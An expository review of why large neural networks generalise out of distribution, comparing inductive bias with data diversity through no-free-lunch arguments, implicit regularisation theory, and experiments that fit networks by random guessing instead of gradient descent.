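# Inductive bias and data diversity as explanations of out-of-distribution generalisation in large neural networks

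## The two explanations and how an experiment can separate them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to do well on inputs that differ in kind from its training examples. Large neural networks often have this ability to a useful degree. A classifier trained on photographs may recognise the same objects in sketches, and a language model may handle a question that combines two subjects never combined in its training text. Training does not directly optimise for this ability, because it scores the network only on its answers to the training examples. Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is inductive bias, meaning that the network's architecture, initial weights and training algorithm together make some rules easier to learn than others. The second is data diversity, meaning that when the training data cover enough kinds of example,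 few wrong rules still fit them all. The two explanations are compatible in principle, but researchers dispute how much each factor contributes and whether either would be enough alone.

### Training, and three ways to leave the training distribution

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. Gradient descent then makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this step many thousands of times. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes one step as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the step size. Networks in practical use often have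 far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data. A network that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolator.

Theory treats training examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. In-distribution generalisation is good performance on new draws from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on draws from a different one. The new distribution can differ in at least three ways. Suppose a network learns to sort red squares from blue circles, all of them computer graphics between one and three centimetres across. A blue square is an unseen combination of familiar parts. A pencil sketch of a red square comes from an unseen domain, where a domain is a group of inputs that share a source or style. A red square forty centimetres across lies in an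 unseen region of the input space, because its parts and style are familiar but its size is outside the training range. A network can succeed on one of these inputs and fail on the other two, so readers can't tell which kinds it handles from the claim that it "generalises out of distribution" alone.

### Why the data alone cannot settle a prediction

Suppose a training set contains only red squares, labelled A, and blue circles, labelled B. A network could learn to sort by shape or by colour, and either rule would get every training example right. The shape rule would put a blue square in A, and the colour rule would put it in B. More red squares and blue circles would not favour either rule, because both fit those too. Two other rules also fit the training data. "A only if the object is both red and square" puts the blue square in B, and "A if the object is red or square" puts it in A.

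A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). If the network uses colour when its makers intended it to use shape, it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. In-distribution tests cannot detect the mistake because both rules score 100% on them.

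More varied data can rule out some of the rules that fit the training set. If blue squares labelled A are added, the colour rule no longer fits, and neither does "both red and square". The shape rule and "red or square" both still fit, but they give a red circle different labels. Adding labelled red circles settles the question here because there are only four possible inputs, but this is harder with more inputs. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a learner that has seen the labels of 1,000 of them still has 2²⁴ ways, nearly 17 million, to label the last 24.

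Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general version, a no-free-lunch theorem, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner sees the right answers for m inputs, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each possible answer, because the answers to the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can vary freely. Every answer therefore has equal support. In their worked example, the inputs and answers are the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0, about 15 quintillion for each. One of them, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) with arithmetic modulo 19, sends 0 to 9, though most people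 would guess that 0 goes to 0.

Experience of which kinds of rule tend to work can refine an inductive bias, but it cannot supply the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to whole problems. If we treat each past problem, with its complete solution, as a single observation, then the next problem is an unseen input, and every possible solution to it again has equal support. They illustrate this with an evolutionary example in which creatures have randomly assigned functions and survive each day only if they give the right answer to that day's input. If the starting population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

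*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theorems give people who train networks little reason to worry. The theorems give every possible labelling equal weight, and nearly all possible labellings are patternless noise, whereas real data are highly compressible. Compressibility is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. By that measure, the problems people care about are far simpler than a random draw would be. So a learner needs some bias, though perhaps not a special one for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues also warn against confusing the failure the theorems prove, that there are problems on which a given learner does badly, with a trained model's failure on shifted inputs. Only the narrower point illustrated by the coloured shapes carries over to the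 OOD case, which is that when the training data fit several rules, something other than the data determines which one the model learns.

### Where a learner's preferences come from

Architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which builds in the assumption that moving an object doesn't change what it is. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists other examples: depth favours functions composed of simpler functions, and attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate the parts of an input, ignores the order of its inputs unless the designer adds position information. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions are available, and the optimiser selects one of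 them.

An architecture also makes some of the functions it can represent far more common than others. Goldblum and colleagues generated short binary sequences from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights. Simple, repetitive sequences were exponentially more probable than complex ones, so this bias towards simplicity did not come from the optimiser or the data.

The initial weights are a second source of inductive bias. Gradient descent starts from them and often ends nearby; in linear regression, as Vardi explains, it ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. For most large models today, the final training stage starts from weights produced by pretraining, an earlier stage that uses a much larger body of data. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because the weights that count as part of the learner in the final stage are a product of the pretraining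 data. Ebtekar and colleagues handle this by treating pretrained weights as background information that the learner already has. Experimenters likewise have to state which stage they are studying.

Training also contributes to inductive bias, through explicit and implicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation is a preference that the designer writes into the loss or the update rule, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Implicit regularisation is the bias that comes from the training algorithm without any such penalty. Researchers disagree about how much it matters, even for in-distribution performance. Vardi presents the common view that most solutions that fit the training data generalise badly, and that gradient descent somehow tends to find the ones that generalise well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues nearly the reverse, that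 in a large network the parameter settings that fit the data and generalise well occupy far more volume than those that fit it and generalise badly. An optimiser would then miss the good settings only if it were biased towards the bad ones. The two views disagree about these relative volumes, which researchers can test by fitting networks without gradient descent.

Nobody yet has a reliable method for choosing among these sources. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes matching an architecture and training method to a dataset as largely trial and error.

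### What "diverse data" has to exclude

Data diversity is the number of distinct tasks, domains, sentence structures or environments in the training data. Three other properties tend to increase with it, and a careless experimenter will attribute their effects to diversity.

Diversity is different from the amount of data. A billion red squares and blue circles make a large dataset with only two kinds of example. Diversity is harder to separate from complexity. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on artificial grammar tasks. They measured diversity by the number of distinct syntax trees in the training set, and complexity by the presence of centre-embedded clauses ("the keys that unlock the cabinet are here"). Diversity determined whether a model followed any general rule or memorised individual sequences, and complexity determined which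 rule it followed. In one test they changed the proportion of centre-embedded sentences while holding the total number of examples fixed, which rules out the amount of data as the cause.

The last is overlap between the training data and the test. Adding blue squares to the training set removes the colour shortcut, but it also makes blue squares in-distribution, so success on them no longer shows any OOD ability. A cleaner experiment would add green and yellow shapes of both kinds and keep blue squares out. This is hard to arrange with data from the web, because a crawl of billions of pages contains sketches, paintings and cartoons as well as photographs, and a "new" domain may appear thousands of times in the training data. This problem is called domain contamination, and it is a central issue in arguments over CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

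### The case for the data

James Betker's blog post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) states the data position most boldly. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker reported that models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point when trained on the same dataset, and that large image generators of quite different design produce the same images. He concluded that model behaviour does not depend on architecture, hyperparameters or optimiser: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." In his view, those choices affect only how efficiently computing power goes into approximating the dataset.

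Betker had watched a great many training runs, but the observation was informal and had no published experiment behind it. It also mostly concerns how models behave on inputs like those they were trained on. Two models can approximate a dataset equally well and still behave differently on inputs the dataset does not contain, as the shape rule and the colour rule do.

Better evidence came two years later from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or language models saved at various points in training. For each checkpoint, the researchers plotted the loss on one body of text against the loss on another, or on a set of benchmark questions. The points from one training set-up lie along a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old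 curve. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. Switching the architecture from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state-space model with a quite different internal design, barely moved it, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

In their direct comparisons of models with about 420 million weights, the average loss on the test tasks was 3.88 for Mamba and 4.04 for Llama when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. On the other two corpora, the architectures differed by 0.03 or less. Training on either of those corpora instead of FineWeb-Edu had a larger effect, raising each architecture's loss by between 0.64 and 0.87.

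This is strong support for the claim that data matter more than the choice among current architectures, at least on this measure. It is weaker support for the claim that diversity matters, because the experiment swapped whole corpora that differ in subject, quality and style, and did not measure how many kinds of thing each contained. The test data were also not guaranteed to be OOD. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that they lacked paired in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets and so compared all combinations. They also suggest that architecture may have made little difference because common architectures share very similar inductive biases, a point that advocates of the data explanation tend to leave out. If so, inductive bias could contribute a great deal to generalisation, but comparing these architectures would not reveal it because the contribution would be the same in every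 run.

### The case for the learner

Wilson's argument relies on what he calls soft inductive biases, which allow every solution but favour some, whereas hard biases rule some out. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, in which each coefficient wⱼ incurs a penalty γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1, so that coefficients on higher powers of x are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, even though the model could also fit a much more complicated curve through the same points. If the data require higher powers, the model uses them. He argues that large networks behave in much the same way, and that larger ones often have a stronger preference for simple solutions than smaller ones.

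A theorem gives the argument its force. Assign every rule h a weight P(h) before looking at the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R̂(h) is the average error on n training examples, R(h) the expected error on new ones, and Δ the range of possible error. The number of rules that the network could have represented appears nowhere. What counts is that the rule it did find fits well and has a high prior weight, and if short descriptions get high weight, any trained network that compresses to a small file qualifies. The guarantees can be informative: Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of weights, at 95% confidence.

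Goldblum and colleagues propose that one preference suits so many problems because real-world data and neural networks both tend towards low complexity. They took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to a convolutional network. The network performed well even though its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless for these images. A bound of the kind described above accounted for nearly all of its accuracy.

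The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The shape rule and the colour rule can both be short, fit the training data perfectly and have the same guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover an OOD example such as a blue square. A preference for simplicity helps outside the training distribution when the rule that holds there is also the simplest one that fits the training data, but it leads the network to the shortcut when the shortcut is simpler.

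Wilson does address extrapolation, and there the training data matter again. Neural networks, unlike most older methods, learn their own measure of similarity. In his example, a network estimates the angle of a face. Two faces at the same angle may have few pixel values in common, but the network learns to represent them alike. It can then estimate the angle of a face turned by 60 degrees after training only on angles far from that one. The architecture makes this learning possible, but the measure of similarity comes from the training examples.

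### Three designs

An experimenter can hold the data fixed and vary the learner. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compared five versions of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights, which differed only in how many attention heads used a sigmoid function. Each version was trained with the same five random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and the versions shared their initial weights and the order of their data. The change made little difference in distribution, but on text from other domains the effect was large and uneven. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) compared two particle physics classifiers, one of which had a soft constraint on its solutions. Both learned to distinguish the sprays of particles left by W bosons from those left by gluons. When top quarks replaced W bosons in the test, the constrained model did better, and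 the unconstrained one ranked the two classes worse than chance.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, describe the same pattern in chemistry, physics, biology and the study of tissue samples: a model's built-in assumptions determine its OOD performance but barely affect its in-distribution performance. They add that the right assumption may come from architecture, pretraining or data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples), so the label "learner" covers some things that others would classify as data.

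When the data is fixed, any difference in outcome must come from the learner. It is harder to tell which part of the learner is responsible, because changing the architecture usually also changes the number of weights and the speed of training. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* used a single architecture for this reason. Comparing models by effective robustness, which is their accuracy on shifted data above what their in-distribution accuracy would predict, partly addresses this problem. The main limit of this design is that a single dataset cannot show whether a choice of learner that matters on narrow data would still matter on broad data.

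The opposite design fixes the learner and varies the data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on rules in which tokens, the units of text, fill particular roles. In the most biased training sets, each token always had the same role, so a model could succeed by memorising the pairings. The test reversed these pairings. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, but those with a larger vocabulary passed. Memorisation still fitted every training example with the larger vocabulary, but the models learned a different rule that also fitted. Diversity can therefore either eliminate a shortcut or make the learner less likely to adopt it, and the second effect depends on the learner's inductive bias. A design with one learner shows that the data made the difference, but cannot show that another learner would have responded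 in the same way.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary both inductive bias and data diversity. For example, it could compare a learner that favours shape with one that favours colour but falls back on shape when colour alone does not fit the data. Researchers could train each learner on a narrow set of red squares and blue circles, and separately on a broad set that includes green and yellow squares and circles. They would then test both learners on blue squares, which neither set contains.

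| Hypothetical accuracy on blue squares | Narrow training set | Broad training set |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that favours shape | 100% | 100% |
| Learner that favours colour | 0% | 100% |

Switching from narrow to broad data raises one learner's score by 100 points and leaves the other's unchanged. Switching learners changes the score by 100 points on narrow data but has no effect on broad data. The effect of each factor therefore depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction, and no single share of the success can be attributed to the data. An experimenter who ran only the top row would conclude that data diversity is irrelevant, and one who ran only the right-hand column would conclude the same about inductive bias.

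Filling the full grid takes a lot of compute. Even with thousands of checkpoints, Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not cover every combination of corpus, architecture and tokeniser, so they matched models on two factors while varying the third. Each cell also needs several runs, because the seed alone can decide the result. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on some mixtures of sentences, and differing only in their seed, scored either 0% or 100% on the OOD test.

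## Networks fitted without gradient descent

The argument for crediting gradient descent with generalisation usually starts from an experiment published in 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) recount in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the network fitted the training images perfectly both times. The same architecture generalised when trained on the correct labels, but it can only have memorised the random ones, because they contain no pattern that could carry over to new images.

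Older learning theory held that models generalise because their limited capacity stops them from memorising the training examples, so they have to find a pattern. This cannot fully explain why large networks generalise, because they have enough capacity to memorise correctly labelled images. Many theorists therefore attributed their generalisation to gradient descent.

### Where gradient descent ends up

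Vardi defines implicit regularisation as a function R of the weights such that, if training reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss weights with the smallest R.

Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the answer 5, so the weights fit whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Infinitely many pairs (w₁, w₂) satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. If training starts from (0, 0), the weights move through points of the form (t, 2t) and stop when t + 4t = 5, which is at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm (distance from zero). If training starts from (5, 0), the error and its gradient are already zero, so the weights stay where they are.

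Both solutions fit the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. In this example R is the distance from the starting weights. A very weak weight-decay penalty would lead to roughly (1, 2) from either start. If the true weights are (5, 0), the smallest-norm solution's prediction on (1, 0) is wrong by 4.

For classification, logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) for each example, where y is +1 or −1 according to the class. If a linear boundary separates the classes, scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the loss, so during training the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that, wherever training starts, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the w with the smallest norm that satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example.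 This solution places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After T steps, the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Vardi cites a later proof that the classifier can generalise well even if training stops much earlier.

The architecture partly determines the implicit bias of gradient descent, meaning the kind of solution it converges to. In a fully connected network without non-linear activations, gradient descent still converges to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary. If each layer can only rescale the inputs separately, it favours predictors that use few of them. For many networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, the known theorems establish only a weaker tendency towards large margins. According to Vardi,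 the bias in residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers, is not well understood.

These theorems identify the solutions that gradient descent reaches, but they do not show that other methods of fitting the same network would reach worse ones. To find that out, researchers had to fit networks without gradient descent.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight at random, ran the network on the training set, and drew again if it got any example wrong. Once a network got every example right, they kept it and measured its accuracy on test images. The procedure never adjusts the weights to improve them, so a surviving network is a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Its test accuracy therefore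 reflects the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

The number of guesses needed limits the method to tiny training sets. If each guessed network had an even chance of classifying each example correctly, one in 65,536 would fit a set of 16 two-class examples, and one in about 4.3 billion would fit a set of 32.

Chiang and colleagues used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 2 to 32 training images. Their network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. This network is large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. The guessed networks still did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

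The researchers explained this with what they called the volume hypothesis. It is essentially Wilson's view that, of the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly.

They also tried methods that can handle more images and classes, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and again found similar generalisation. They acknowledged that these searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly, because they do not sample solutions at random. An earlier experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had the same limitation. It compared eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods on VGG13, a larger image network, and all thirteen generalised far better than a linear model.

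The claim that guess and check matched SGD depends on comparing only networks with similar losses. Two networks can label every training image correctly and still have different losses, because one may separate the classes by a wider margin. Chiang and colleagues adjusted the losses for the size of the weights, grouped the networks by loss, and compared the two methods within each group. They noted that SGD would have done much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks had higher losses. The grouping is a serious weakness, because if gradient descent helps by finding wider margins, comparing only networks with similar margins removes the benefit that the experiment is supposed to measure.

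Peleg and Hein found a further problem with the starting weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs, so once SGD has classified every training image correctly, the loss is already low and its slope nearly flat. Training then more or less stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the images. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts.

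Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNet networks for each method, fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard way of scaling starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. When they started SGD from guessed networks, further training improved almost all of them, even though these networks already fitted every training image.

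Both the network and its training method matter in these results. Guess and check scored far above the 50% expected from chance, without gradient descent. But properly initialised SGD cut the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, too large a reduction to call a secondary effect.

### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers). They used a fully connected network, a small residual network and LeNet. They fitted 100 networks by each method at each training-set size, and repeated this with four different sets of images. They attributed the effect of a change in width or depth to the architecture if it appeared alike in guessed and trained networks, and to SGD if it appeared only in the trained ones.

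Extra width improved the networks trained by SGD but mostly left the guessed ones unchanged. The probability that a random network would fit the training images also stayed the same. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which finds solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks also improve with width, but that result depended on how they adjusted the losses. When Peleg and Hein instead adjusted them by how steeply the network's output changes with its input, guessed networks within a given loss group got worse with width. For this reason, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

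Depth had a different effect. Guessed networks consistently got worse with more layers, while trained ones got worse or stayed the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training images. SGD could compensate for the extra layers on easy digit pairs such as 0 and 7, but not on 3 and 5 or on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, and they limit this conclusion to very small training sets, since deep networks are known to do well with enough data.

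One result suggests that the training data matters. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised well when they trained it on 400 images. Weights that generalise well therefore existed for that network, but SGD did not find them with only a few images.

### What the theorems assume

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. They call this narrow network the teacher. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a network fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average. In effect it picks from a list of about 1/p functions, all drawn without reference to the training data. The number of examples needed to choose safely from such a list grows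 only with the logarithm of its length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

[log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε.

This is useful only if p, the probability that random weights copy the teacher, is not too small. A wide network can copy a narrow one in many ways, which makes p larger. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A student (the network being fitted) with one hidden layer copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights. For example, with 100 inputs, 5 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights have to take particular values. So p is at least Q⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, whereas it would be Q⁻¹⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ if every weight had to take a particular value. Uniformly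 random weights favour simple functions because a wide network can copy them in many more ways than it can copy complex ones.

The theorem is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results. It gives a number of examples sufficient for guess and check to work, but SGD might need fewer. It is also unlikely to guarantee much for a training set of 16 images.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries, and it represents its answer as a product of several weight matrices. The number of weight matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width. The hidden matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are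 combinations of a few rows. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row.

The first theorem covers linear and tanh activations, among others. It shows that as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single set of weights and ignoring the training data. This happens because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix with independent random entries, so matching the measured sums gives no information about the unmeasured ones. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix in at least some of these cases, where the network has two layers and linear activation and the measurements are suitable.

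Alexander and colleagues' second theorem shows that guess and check improves with depth, with the probability of failure falling towards zero in proportion to one over the depth. The product of many random matrices is very likely to be close to rank one, so a deep random network that fits the measurements probably already has the right form. They confirmed both patterns in experiments with 5-by-5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, using eight random seeds for each setting.

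| | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check on images (Peleg and Hein) | little change | worse |
| SGD on images (Peleg and Hein) | better | worse or no change |
| Guess and check on matrices (Alexander and colleagues) | falls to chance | better |
| Gradient descent on matrices (Alexander and colleagues) | good throughout | good throughout |

The results on depth disagree because they use different tasks. The depth theorem requires a hidden matrix of rank one, linear activations and random weights rescaled so that their product keeps a fixed size. Under these conditions, deep random networks tend to produce the kind of answer that is correct. There is no such match for handwritten digits or photographs, and Peleg and Hein's networks used ReLU activations and had at most 32 training images. Depth helps guess and check when the functions that deep random networks tend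 to compute resemble the true one, so neither result shows that depth is good or bad in general.

The results on width also appear to conflict, since Buzaglo and colleagues prove that wide random networks generalise and Alexander and colleagues prove that they don't. But Buzaglo's guarantee requires more examples as the student network gets wider, although this number grows slowly compared with the student's total number of weights. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity, so the guarantee eventually stops applying. Their theorem also counts a network as fitting when its training loss is below a fixed threshold, and they note that a stricter threshold for wider networks might restore generalisation.

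Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved the strongest guarantee. They show that the error of a random interpolator becomes exactly zero once the number of training examples reaches

d − d₀ + 1,

where d is the number of weights in the student and d₀ is the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher exactly. Each training example adds an equation and removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong solutions that still fit. Eventually that set has fewer dimensions than the set of correct ones, and a random draw has no chance of landing in it, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

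The assumptions are strong. The labels contain no noise, the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, and both are analytic functions (smooth enough to equal a power series near every point), which excludes ReLU. For networks with linear activations, Yoshida and colleagues show that the required number of examples is at most one more than the number of weights in the teacher, however large the student. This is less surprising than it sounds, because m + 1 examples in general position are enough to determine a linear function of m inputs plus a constant, and their bound is never lower than m + 1. With that many examples, the learner's preference among linear functions no longer matters. In Alexander's experiments, the 15 measurements leave many 5-by-5 matrices possible, so the learner's preference decides the outcome.

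Yoshida and colleagues also report that their threshold agrees with the test losses of LeNet on MNIST. Guess and check required too much computation for this test, so they fitted the networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They obtained similar results with pattern search, but the main experiment used the kind of algorithm whose influence the theorem is meant to exclude.

### More data reduces the advantage of gradient descent

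Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the experiments for and against the volume hypothesis had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets, with simulation methods borrowed from molecular dynamics, and found that for many models the most common solutions generalised about as well as those found by highly optimised SGD, or better.

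To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. This makes the number of networks finite, though the smallest architecture has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ of them. They used the Wang–Landau method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The method flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination and often rejects a move to a more common one. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to correct. Among networks that fit every training image, the most common test accuracy is the one that guess and check would almost certainly produce.

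They applied this to three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This trend is the best available explanation of the conflicting results, although 600 images is few and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

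*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, by Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), suggests that the amount of data matters because, with little data, solutions that generalise poorly can occupy a larger volume than ones that generalise well. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and measured the region around each solution in which the training loss stayed low, by moving away from it in 500 random directions. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits a subset containing 1% of them, so it is one of the solutions available to a learner that sees only the subset. It generalises far better than a network trained on the subset alone, but the low-loss region around it is far smaller.

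Adding data shrinks almost all of these regions, but those around poor solutions shrink faster. The regions around solutions that generalise well therefore become relatively larger, and training becomes more likely to find those solutions. Fan and colleagues found exceptions in modular arithmetic and in a toy problem with spiral-shaped classes, where networks trained on less data sometimes had the smaller regions. Their method measures only the volume reachable in a straight line from a solution, and the solutions come from gradient-based training, so it does not measure the total volume of good and bad solutions.

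These results suggest that good generalisation depends on the data as well as the architecture. The architecture determines how much volume each function occupies and the data determine which functions fit the training set. With 1% of MNIST, most of what fits generalises poorly. But the experiments vary only the amount of data. All 60,000 images are of the same ten digits, so the experiments don't show whether making the training set more diverse, without enlarging it, would have a similar effect.

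### Simple functions, and tasks that need complex ones

The volume hypothesis requires good solutions to be common, and the usual explanation is that architectures favour simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues found this preference in untrained copies of GPT-2. According to Pakman and colleagues, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of a random network computing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. When Mingard's group weakened the preference by pushing the networks into a "chaotic" regime, generalisation got worse. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation that the preference affects generalisation.

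In 2021 Mingard and other colleagues went further, arguing that SGD finds functions with nearly the same probabilities as random sampling would. Peleg and Hein object that the argument relies on approximations for infinitely wide networks. Their own results for practical networks and small training sets contradict it, because guess and check would have scored about the same as SGD if the argument held.

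In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues trace much of the preference for simple functions to the activation function. Earlier work had shown that ReLU is largely responsible for this preference in typical architectures, and they asked whether other activation functions would suit some tasks better. In their method, an inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts about 50 points that define the function's shape to improve accuracy on examples the inner loop did not use. They measured complexity by adding up all the changes in the network's output along a straight line between two training examples.

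For image classification, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many current networks use. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers had already found a good design for images by trial and error.

The results changed when the network had to predict each image's class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Although the images and classes were the same, ReLU networks did much worse on this regression task, and learned activation functions improved accuracy considerably. More complex functions were also more accurate, which was not true for classification. A simple function changes gradually between examples, whereas this task requires sudden jumps between unrelated values.

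Tabular data pose a similar problem, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can completely change the correct answer. On 16 tabular datasets, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and those with a separate learned function for each input column sometimes beat them. Teney and colleagues also report that the choice of activation function can affect which image features a network uses when a shortcut is available.

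A preference for simple functions is an assumption about the task that can be wrong. The better assumptions in these experiments also came from data, because the outer loop chose each activation function by its accuracy on examples from the task.

### Small networks and familiar test images

Random sampling has so far fitted only small networks to small training sets. The largest network in Pakman's experiments had about 152,000 two-valued weights. Plain guess and check cannot fit much larger training sets than it already has, because with even odds of classifying each image correctly, fitting 600 two-class images would take about 2⁶⁰⁰ guesses.

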